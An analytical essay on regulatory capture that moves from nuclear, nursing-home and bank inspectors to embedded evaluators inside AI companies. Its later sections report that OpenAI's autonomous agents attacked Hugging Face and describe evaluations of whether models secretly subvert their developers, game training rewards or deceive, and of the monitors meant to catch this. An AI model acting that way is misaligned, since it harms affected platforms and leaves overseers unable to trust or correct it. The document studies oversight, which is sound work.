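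A regulator and a firm can also agree on what a rule means and both be wrong. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts two ways of reading a regulation. In the first, each side tries to understand what the other means, as people do in conversation. In the second, which draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the reader looks for the meaning that makes the best sense of the rule and its purpose. An inspector and a plant manager who talk every day may become very good at understanding each other but forget to ask which reading makes the best sense of the rule.

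An agency can find out whether its resident inspector has a private understanding with the plant by writing up ten of his decisions, removing the names, and asking inspectors at other sites what they would have done. If most of them would have decided the same way, he is interpreting the rules as the rest of the agency does. If they would have been stricter in eight of the ten cases, he needs to explain why. He may have a good answer, since he knows the equipment and they don't, but his colleagues can judge his explanation too.

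### What can go down the drain

The best description of insiders bringing conduct closer to the rules is Huising and Silbey's *Governing the gap* (2011), which draws on six years of fieldwork at an American research university they call Eastern. In 1999 the EPA spent five days inspecting the university, which had more than 500 laboratories, and recorded over 3,000 violations, nearly all minor. The agency's main complaint was that it couldn't tell who was responsible for what. Eastern avoided a court fight by promising to build a management system for environmental and safety rules, and it hired coordinators to visit the laboratories and get scientists to follow the rules.

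The coordinators had worked in laboratories but knew little about the rules, and Eastern's older safety specialists, who knew a great deal, mostly ignored them. Scientists kept freezers and bicycles in the corridors, and when a coordinator asked how much of a corridor had to be clear, a specialist told him that it depended on the corridor. The specialists had the sort of shared understanding that Black describes, but nobody outside the group could use it. Meanwhile, a city inspector had emptied one building until its corridors were clear enough to satisfy him.

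The coordinators also tried to find out what scientists could pour down the sink. They met every week to compare what they had heard from scientists, specialists, the people who ran the buildings and one coordinator's spouse, who knew how strong a bleach solution had to be to decontaminate blood. Some scientists thought that a tank in the basement would purify whatever they poured away. This had been true in one old building and was partly true in some others. But scientists had kept the habit when they moved laboratories and had taught it to their students, so people were pouring the same things down drains that weren't connected to a tank.

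The coordinators settled on a sticker above the sinks listing 11 kinds of substance that could go down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and this one would create more waste than necessary. The coordinators agreed the list was imperfect, but thought it would produce better compliance overall than advice that changed from room to room.

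Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation. People who understand how the parts of an organisation depend on one another keep its conduct close to the rules, while accepting that it will never match them exactly. In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA returned and declared the university compliant, although it knew scientists still sometimes broke some rules.

Eastern was a favourable case because the researchers picked it for its leaders' commitment and free spending. The coordinators worked for the university, not a regulator, and the evidence of success is the EPA's verdict rather than a second count of violations. In a later article, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey (2013) write that academic laboratories often escape rules, partly because professors have high status and outsiders can't follow their work. An inspector among bankers or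 reactor engineers would face the same two obstacles.

Still, the sticker suggests a way to tell this kind of accommodation from capture. It made more work for some of the scientists, who now had to bottle liquids that they could lawfully have poured away. Nearly all of a captured inspector's departures from the written rule would save the firm money or trouble. A reviewer can therefore list an inspector's departures from the rule and check whether any of them made things harder for the firm.

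Huising and Silbey think three conditions made relational regulation possible: outside inspectors were going to come back, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their superiors mostly left them alone. A captured inspector would benefit equally from the last two. An agency that gives its resident inspectors time and freedom to learn a site therefore needs outside inspections even more than one that keeps them busy with checklists.

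### When the firm's procedure becomes the standard

The drain habit began as a lawful exception and lost its justification when people moved buildings. A rule can also weaken because officials start to accept a firm's own procedures as proof that it obeys the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations that are supposed to follow it. Her main example was American employment law, where the process went roughly like this:

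1. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 without spelling out what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Employers created visible signs of good faith, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other employers as protection against lawsuits, and they became what a respectable firm was expected to have.
4. Judges began to treat the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without looking closely at whether they worked.
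5. Employers then had a legal reason to adopt the procedures, whatever effect these had on discrimination.

In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the protection on offer. The rule is sensible if the complaints procedure works, but Edelman worried that courts would look at the procedure on paper without checking whether it worked.

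All of this can happen without a firm corrupting a judge, and a resident inspector is at least as exposed as a judge. He may help a plant write a maintenance procedure and later have to decide whether it is good enough. Australia's nursing home accreditation agency partly guarded against this by allowing its inspectors to discuss possible solutions with a home but forbidding them to recommend one.

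The procedure does harm when compliance with it is only symbolic. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, describe an American nursing home that inspectors had forced to put goals into its residents' care plans. The home wrote goals it could hardly fail to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". Its staff had no training in resuscitation, and for three weeks they had given many residents their evening sleeping pills in the morning. The inspectors thought the state should probably close the home, but they did little because a lawyer had recently given them a miserable time over another case. They were tired and intimidated rather than friendly, but they treated the home as leniently as a friend would have.

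Sometimes a procedure does work, and an inspector who assumes it is for show will be unfair to a good firm. An inspector can find out by starting with what the rule protects and working back to the paperwork. In 2005 an Australian inspector on a short follow-up visit noticed an old dressing on a resident's wound. Without mentioning it, she asked the nurse in charge how she kept track of wounds, and the nurse said she followed them through the incident report. The wound wasn't in it. The inspector then checked the files of another resident and of one who had recently died, and found that staff hadn't followed up those wounds in the care plans either. The nurse said that the care was good and only the documentation had lapsed. If the inspector had started with the incident report, the system would have seemed to work, because the report didn't include the wounds that staff had failed to record.

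### Getting used to the damage

Standards can also slip where everyone takes safety seriously and writes everything down. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven people, and called what she found the normalisation of deviance. Each of the shuttle's booster rockets had several segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but it did. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers repeatedly went through much the same sequence:

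1. A flight came back with damage to a ring.
2. Engineers treated the damage as a possible danger and investigated it.
3. They calculated that the ring would have held even with worse damage, so they classed the risk as acceptable and recorded their reasons.
4. Later flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation.
5. When a flight came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

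On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. They couldn't prove it with the data they had, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan thought that pressure to keep to the schedule had gradually changed what people regarded as normal. Most of them were following NASA's procedures and did not believe they were doing anything wrong. Her account differed from a common explanation that managers under this pressure had knowingly gambled. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found a similar history of accepting damage, in that case from foam that came off the fuel tank.

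Small steps add up quickly. Suppose an inspector will accept a leak that is 5 percent worse than the last one he accepted. After n acceptances, the leak he tolerates is

L = L₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where L₀ is the leak that the rule allows. After 14 acceptances, L is about twice L₀, yet the inspector has never accepted anything much worse than what he saw the time before. A newcomer who compares the leak with the written limit sees the whole difference at once, which is one reason to send residents to other sites for a week or bring outsiders to theirs.

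Organisations have to learn from experience, and many odd readings are harmless. To tell learning from normalisation, a reviewer can look at when people set their limits. Engineers who understand a leak can say in advance how large it may safely become and what they will do if it gets larger, and then do it. If they instead raise the limit each time the leak passes it, the limit only describes what has already happened. The reviewer can plot the limit and the measurements by date on one chart to see which rose first.

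Good records help to separate normalisation from deliberate favours. An inspector who has sincerely come to think that a leak is normal will usually write down why, while one who is doing the plant a favour would rather write nothing. Good records don't rule out normalisation, since the NASA engineers documented each decision to accept more damage. Normalisation and favours can also occur together, because sympathy for a plant can make an inspector readier to accept its explanations.

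### What inspectors' attitudes reveal

All of these processes change what an inspector believes, so asking inspectors what they think might reveal them. In a survey of Australian nursing home inspectors, Makkai and Braithwaite got answers from 173 inspectors about their attitudes and careers, which they could compare with how strictly the inspectors had rated 410 homes.

The survey found three separate dimensions of capture: sympathy with firms' problems, lack of toughness, and identification with the industry. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped for a job in the industry tended to identify and sympathise with it more. But these effects were small and inconsistent, as Braithwaite and colleagues later wrote in their 2007 book.

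Inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little about how strictly they rated homes. An inspector who sympathised with an owner could still fail the owner's home. An agency that screened its inspectors with a questionnaire about their attitudes would therefore remove some strict inspectors and keep some lenient ones.

Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation, rather than being a lasting trait of certain people, and needs remedies that fit the situation. They considered broad bans on hiring from the industry a mistake. If they are right, the same inspector may be strict at one plant and soft at the next, so an agency has to check the inspector's work at each site. Embedded inspectors might be more consistent because they stay in one situation for years, but the survey doesn't show whether they are, since it covered people who visited many nursing homes.

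Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. This can make an agency softer even if no inspector's attitude changes. Suppose that half of an agency's 100 inspectors are tough, that 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the others quit every year, and that half of all recruits are tough. The number of tough inspectors will fall towards 33, where as many tough inspectors join as leave each year. A study of how attitudes change with length of service would miss this if it followed only the inspectors who stayed.

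These results are also old. In their 2007 book, Braithwaite and colleagues doubted that they would find the same thing about careers again, because jobs in corporate compliance had become far more plentiful and better paid. They had begun to suspect that some inspectors were softening their decisions in the hope of getting such jobs, which would be difficult to prove. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, while an inspector who hopes for a job needs only to notice whom the industry has hired before. Carpenter and Moss's test will therefore miss much of this kind of capture because, unlike counting violations, it requires evidence that the industry intended the result.

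### Inspecting the same plant twice

An agency's own figures can't distinguish shared norms from capture, because fewer penalties can mean better compliance or weaker policing, as Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining* explains for banks. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) describes an attempt to tell which by comparing the Fed with other bank regulators. The comparison is worth making, but the regulators oversee different banks, so a difference between them may come from the banks.

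A second inspection of the same site avoids this problem. The resident inspector and a team that doesn't know his findings each inspect the plant, and someone compares their lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Let N be the true number of violations. The resident finds a share p of them and the team finds a share q. If the two searches are independent, then on average

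resident's findings = Np

team's findings = Nq

found by both = Npq

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves N, so

estimated total = resident's findings × team's findings ÷ number found by both

The resident's detection rate is simply the share of the team's findings that he also found. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's findings | 40 | 20 |
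| Team's findings | 45 | 24 |
| Found by both | 36 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 40 × 45 ÷ 36 = 50 | 20 × 24 ÷ 12 = 40 |
| Resident's detection rate | 36 ÷ 45 = 80% | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |
| Team's detection rate | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Violations the resident missed | 10 | 20 |

Violations fell by a fifth, but the resident inspector's reports show them halving because he missed twice as many as before. The plant has improved and the inspection has got worse, so the shared-norms and capture hypotheses about contact are both partly right here.

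The fall in the resident's detection rate should be compared with any change in the team's. Here the team's rate fell too, from 90 to 60 percent, and the team has no personal ties to the plant, so the resident may not be to blame. Perhaps managers have fixed the obvious faults and left the obscure ones, or have learned to hide things. Suppose instead that the team had found 36 violations in year two, 18 of which the resident also found. The estimated total would still be 40 and the resident's rate 50 percent, but the team's rate would have stayed at 90 percent, which would mean that the change was in the resident.

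Even then, the resident may have overlooked violations or noticed them and let them pass. To tell which, an agency can have him keep a private log of everything he sees, including what he decides not to report, and hand it over before the team arrives. If a violation missing from his reports is in the log, he chose to let it pass, and the agency can ask him why. If it isn't in the log, he either overlooked it or deliberately left it out there too.

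Because the sample is small, the fall in the resident's detection rate from 80 to 50 percent has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. The rate probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. An agency should pool data from several sites or years before it acts on a smaller change.

The method also assumes that the two inspections are independent and that the plant's faults don't change between them. If the resident shows the team around, they will look in the same places and find the same things, and he will seem better than he is. If they divide the plant between them, their findings will overlap little and he will seem worse than he is. The team should choose its own route and inspect soon after the resident does, before the plant fixes what he found or new faults appear.

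The other assumption, that all violations are equally easy to see, is never quite true. Suppose a plant has 100 violations, and each of two inspections finds 80 percent of the 50 easy ones and 20 percent of the 50 hard ones. Each inspection then finds 50 violations, and on average 34 are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 74 instead of 100, and a detection rate of 68 percent instead of 50. Doing the calculation separately for different kinds of violation reduces the error if the kinds separate the easy violations from the hard ones.

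The formula doesn't help with violations that neither side would recognise. In the Australian nursing home study, independent raters agreed almost perfectly, with reliability scores of 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1. Yet inspectors passed 94 percent of homes on keeping residents free from pain, and Braithwaite and colleagues thought this was because the inspectors paid less attention to pain than American inspectors did. The Australian inspectors were less likely to ask residents whether they were in pain or to check whether staff recorded it. A second team from the same agency would have passed the same homes. A team used for this test should therefore include people with different training, and at Davis-Besse it would have needed someone who knew what boric acid does to steel.

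An agency could also plant harmless faults, such as an out-of-date label or a wrong entry in a training log, and see how many the resident finds. Because it knows how many faults it planted, it needs neither assumption. But this works only for faults that are safe to create, which are rarely the ones that matter most, and a resident who discovers the trick may trust the agency less.

### What to look for in the records

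A second team is expensive, so most agencies could send one only now and then. Between its visits, a reviewer who has never worked at the site can check four things in the agency's files:

- How often managers overrule findings. The agency needs to keep every draft finding, with the name of whoever removed it and the reason, as the OCC has begun to do for its large banks. A high rate may only mean that an inspector writes weak findings. It is more worrying if the removals follow calls from the firm, or if the agency's specialists disagreed with them.
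- How long the agency takes to escalate. The reviewer should count the days from the first record of a problem to the first formal step, and should include cases that are still open, or the slowest ones will drop out of the average. Columbia SIPA (2026) summarises research on banks that found supervision works best when it acts early and that delay makes failures worse. Batista, in *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, writes of "hidden grace periods" in bank supervision. One Australian nursing home inspector, who had decided to quit, complained that the resident was often dead by the time the agency dealt with a violation.
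- Exceptions that nobody can explain. Each exception should have a reason, an owner and an end date. The reviewer picks some at random and checks whether the reason still holds, which at Eastern would have meant going down to the basement to look for the tank.
- Rules that change to fit what the firm already does. An agency may have good grounds for relaxing a rule, but the change will also make its record look better. In *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, American Banker reports that Fed supervisors closed or downgraded a number of findings to match the agency's new operating principles, though findings had been falling substantially even without the change. A reviewer can apply the old rule to a sample of new cases and count how many would have been violations.

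## Putting outside evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody can run those checks on American AI developers yet, because no agency examines them as the OCC examines banks. Instead, some frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to invite evaluators from private and non-profit organisations into their offices. These embedded evaluators get desks, computers and some access to internal systems. Each company negotiates its own terms, so the same evaluator can work under very different rules at two companies.

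### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had reason to offer something, because OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Both companies later made a similar but vaguer promise in a White House accord.

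Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do the same for other AI developers, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported.

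On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six people on the team are in the highest of three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
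2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
3. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and the access of an employee.

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. A barrier separates the team from the rest of METR (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it cuts the team off from the colleagues best placed to notice if its members are becoming too sympathetic to the company.

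### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave each a different task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models.
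- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure that a model's training rewards.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than to inspection. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other three evaluators will check OpenAI's claims. Apollo, for example, will test four of these claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

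Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The table compares these terms and Apollo's with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and documents, depending on the task |
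| Staff interviews | Employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, with the same exceptions | Apollo can talk to pre-approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Length of stay | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks from early December for Transluce |
| Payment | None | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
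| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic's criteria rule out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Publication | METR publishes without needing approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce will publish one, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
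| Redaction | Narrow categories, set in advance | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, and Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can report what OpenAI refused |

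### Falling short of "employee-level"

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, said the programme treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which largely follows NPR's story.

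OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and that it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and with credible partners, but he notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

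A narrow task has some advantages, since six people who can look at everything may finish very little, while Apollo has four claims that evidence could contradict. The limits on Apollo's conversations with employees are harder to defend. In the mines Braithwaite studied, safety directors privately tipped off inspectors. An OpenAI employee who wants to do the same but isn't already on the list can't talk to Apollo until the company knows about the conversation. OpenAI chose the employees on the list, though they may still be candid.

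Access to Slack would let evaluators see how managers discussed a warning before dismissing it, which is the sort of record GAO found missing at the OCC. It would also expose many private and commercially sensitive conversations, and employees who knew outsiders were reading might have their frank discussions elsewhere. A company could reduce both problems by letting evaluators search only the messages connected to a particular incident.

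Employees' willingness to talk to evaluators also depends on what happened to colleagues who did. Two researchers OpenAI fired have linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI denies any connection. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer, cites the company's firings in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as a sign of the dangers of self-policing. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage employees from talking. A written promise that nobody will suffer for talking to an evaluator would help a little, though the pay and furlough decisions at Boeing suggest that such a promise is hard to enforce.

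Security gives the companies a better reason for caution than embarrassment does. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A team that has studied the insides of several AI companies would be an attractive target for spies. That risk justifies company laptops, on-site work and security checks on staff, but not a rule about which employees may describe a problem.

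### What a company can cut from a report

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. The worry is understandable, since a detail of a model's training can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

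Much of the press coverage was about whether the companies could veto publication. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Some control makes sense there, because a report on biological weapons could help someone build one, but a right to redact could let the company remove the dangerous details without letting it suppress the conclusion. Anthropic has no veto over METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and that METR is free to tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified.

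OpenAI has broader rights, though still not a general veto. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule's weakness is that an unfavourable finding nearly always contains some confidential detail.

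Readers could check for selective cuts if evaluators published how many unfavourable passages and how many other passages a draft contained, and how many of each the company removed. For example, a company that removed 10 of 20 unfavourable passages and 6 of 60 neutral or favourable ones would have cut 50 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Some of that gap may be innocent, because evaluators give more detail when they criticise, but the company would still need to explain a gap that large. Publishing the counts would reveal no secrets.

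Transluce accepted tighter limits. OpenAI can ask it to remove "other non-public information", which could describe almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the public may learn least about the models that the programme is largely meant to cover.

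The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could act on it. INPO's confidential reports on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant also reached people who could act, but those people did little until the government closed the plant. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers and may do better, but the public could not easily find out whether it had.

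An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but still lets Apollo use tips to decide where to look, which is their main value. It works badly for facts that leave no trace, such as a manager telling someone not to write a concern down.

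The companies may also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside evaluators in September included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. This is sensible when evaluators find a way around a safeguard, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. There is less reason to wait if they find that the company ignored a warning, since nobody can exploit that information. A fixed deadline would prevent companies from extending a delay of weeks to years.

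METR had asked for more than OpenAI gave it. On 14 October it proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that they disclose any redactions or limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than this, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR agreed to go ahead. It probably expects to learn something useful anyway, but its choice also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the alternative is to stay outside the company.

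### Who pays and who chooses

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or reward it in any way that depends on its findings.

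Accenture appears to fail the second condition. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. It says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but that it is paying now because the work is urgent.

The fee may matter less than it seems to. Accenture reports annual revenue of about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of revenue. But the evaluators work for Faculty, a smaller business that could depend heavily on one such client. Faculty also tests models for other AI companies, which will notice how it treats Anthropic.

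METR takes no compensation for assessing risks. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money, but not friendship and shared background, which Kwak thought influenced bank regulators most. People who evaluate AI models and people who build them often trained together and worry about the same risks. Those ties could make evaluators lenient, but could also make engineers more willing to admit problems to them.

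Access to models benefits evaluators much as a fee would. AI companies give METR free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges, and METR couldn't do much of its work without them. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, much as polluting plants in Gujarat could replace an honest auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individuals Transluce sends. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but the arrangement would be more reassuring if OpenAI had to give its reason each time it turned someone down.

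Someone else could assign the evaluators, but there are few of them. METR already works with both companies, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. With so few evaluators, a fixed term might work better than random assignment. If a company agreed to host an evaluator for two years and could end the arrangement early only for a stated cause, it would have less power to punish the evaluator for a critical report.

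OpenAI's cooling-off periods address another temptation, the prospect of a job, but such rules don't cover an offer to buy the evaluator's whole organisation. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day accept such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer. The rules should bar a company from buying its evaluator during the assessment and for some time afterwards.

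### How long evaluators need

Inspectors report fewer violations when they return to a place they know, but familiarity is not yet a serious danger at OpenAI. Transluce's evaluators will be there for six weeks and will spend part of that time learning where things are. Some of what they learn will soon be out of date, because an AI company keeps changing its models and tools.

A simple model shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that each month an evaluator learns a share a of whatever they don't yet understand about the company's systems, while a share b of what they do understand becomes obsolete. If they understand a share u this month, then next month they will understand

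u + a(1 − u) − bu

Their understanding stops growing when the amount they learn equals the amount they lose, so that a(1 − u) = bu. Solving for u gives a ceiling of

u = a / (a + b)

An evaluator who starts with no knowledge will, after n months, have reached

u = [a / (a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ]

With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the ceiling is 75 percent. The evaluator understands about 40 percent of the systems after six weeks, 65 percent after four months and almost 75 percent after a year. At a nuclear plant, where equipment changes slowly, b might be 0.01, which would raise the ceiling to about 97 percent.

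On these numbers, a six-week pilot ends while the evaluators are still learning fast. Staying much longer than a year adds almost nothing to their understanding, while their attention probably keeps fading. Evaluators at AI companies should therefore stay longer than OpenAI's pilots allow but rotate much sooner than resident inspectors at nuclear plants have to. But nobody has measured a or b, and evaluators usually know something about a company before they arrive. METR, for example, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its team moved in.

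Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had little time at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They initially had two days, and two further invitations brought the total to six, or at most 18 working days between them. There was so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

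This resembles Davis-Besse, where inspectors had seen the rust but didn't understand it. Wider access would give evaluators more to read without making them better at recognising what matters. At some point, another evaluator or a better tool for reading transcripts would help more than access to another database.

OpenAI could use the method described earlier for a resident inspector and a visiting team to estimate how much its evaluators miss. For example, METR and Apollo would review the same transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) without seeing each other's results.

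Each evaluator now has a different task, so their findings will overlap too little for such a calculation. The calculation would also make their work look more thorough than it was if both used similar AI agents to do the reading, because they would tend to miss the same things. At least one team should read a random sample by hand.

### What evaluators have published

The evidence so far suggests that METR is willing to criticise its hosts. Before it had a team inside Anthropic, it reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate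 answers to such questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the speedup was significant, and the findings led some people to call for new regulation. Anthropic would therefore have had a motive to block the report if it could have.

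One or two critical reports don't prove that an evaluator will stay independent, and METR's team has only just arrived. The February review will be a useful baseline for later ones because it shows how severe METR was before its staff worked alongside Anthropic's. If later reviews are gentler, either Anthropic's reports have improved or METR's standards have slipped. To find out which, METR could have staff on the other side of its internal barrier review the same risk report from the outside, then publish both verdicts.

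SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, but under terms that required Anthropic's approval. Such a review can still be informative, though readers can't conclude much from its omissions. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have yet to report, since Transluce's pilot was not due to begin until December.

### Where the comparison with bank examiners fails

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. It is right that the purpose is similar, because in both cases the public can't see the risks, the company can't publish everything, and outsiders working inside the company may notice trouble before it spreads.

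The OCC had an average of 36 examiners for each large bank in 2018, or 432 months of work a year, while Apollo's six people will put in 24 months of work in total. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Evaluators may not need to match the OCC's numbers, because a large bank has far more staff than an AI company. But Krell is probably right that a team of six will spend much of its time keeping up with the documents, and that something important may go unread.

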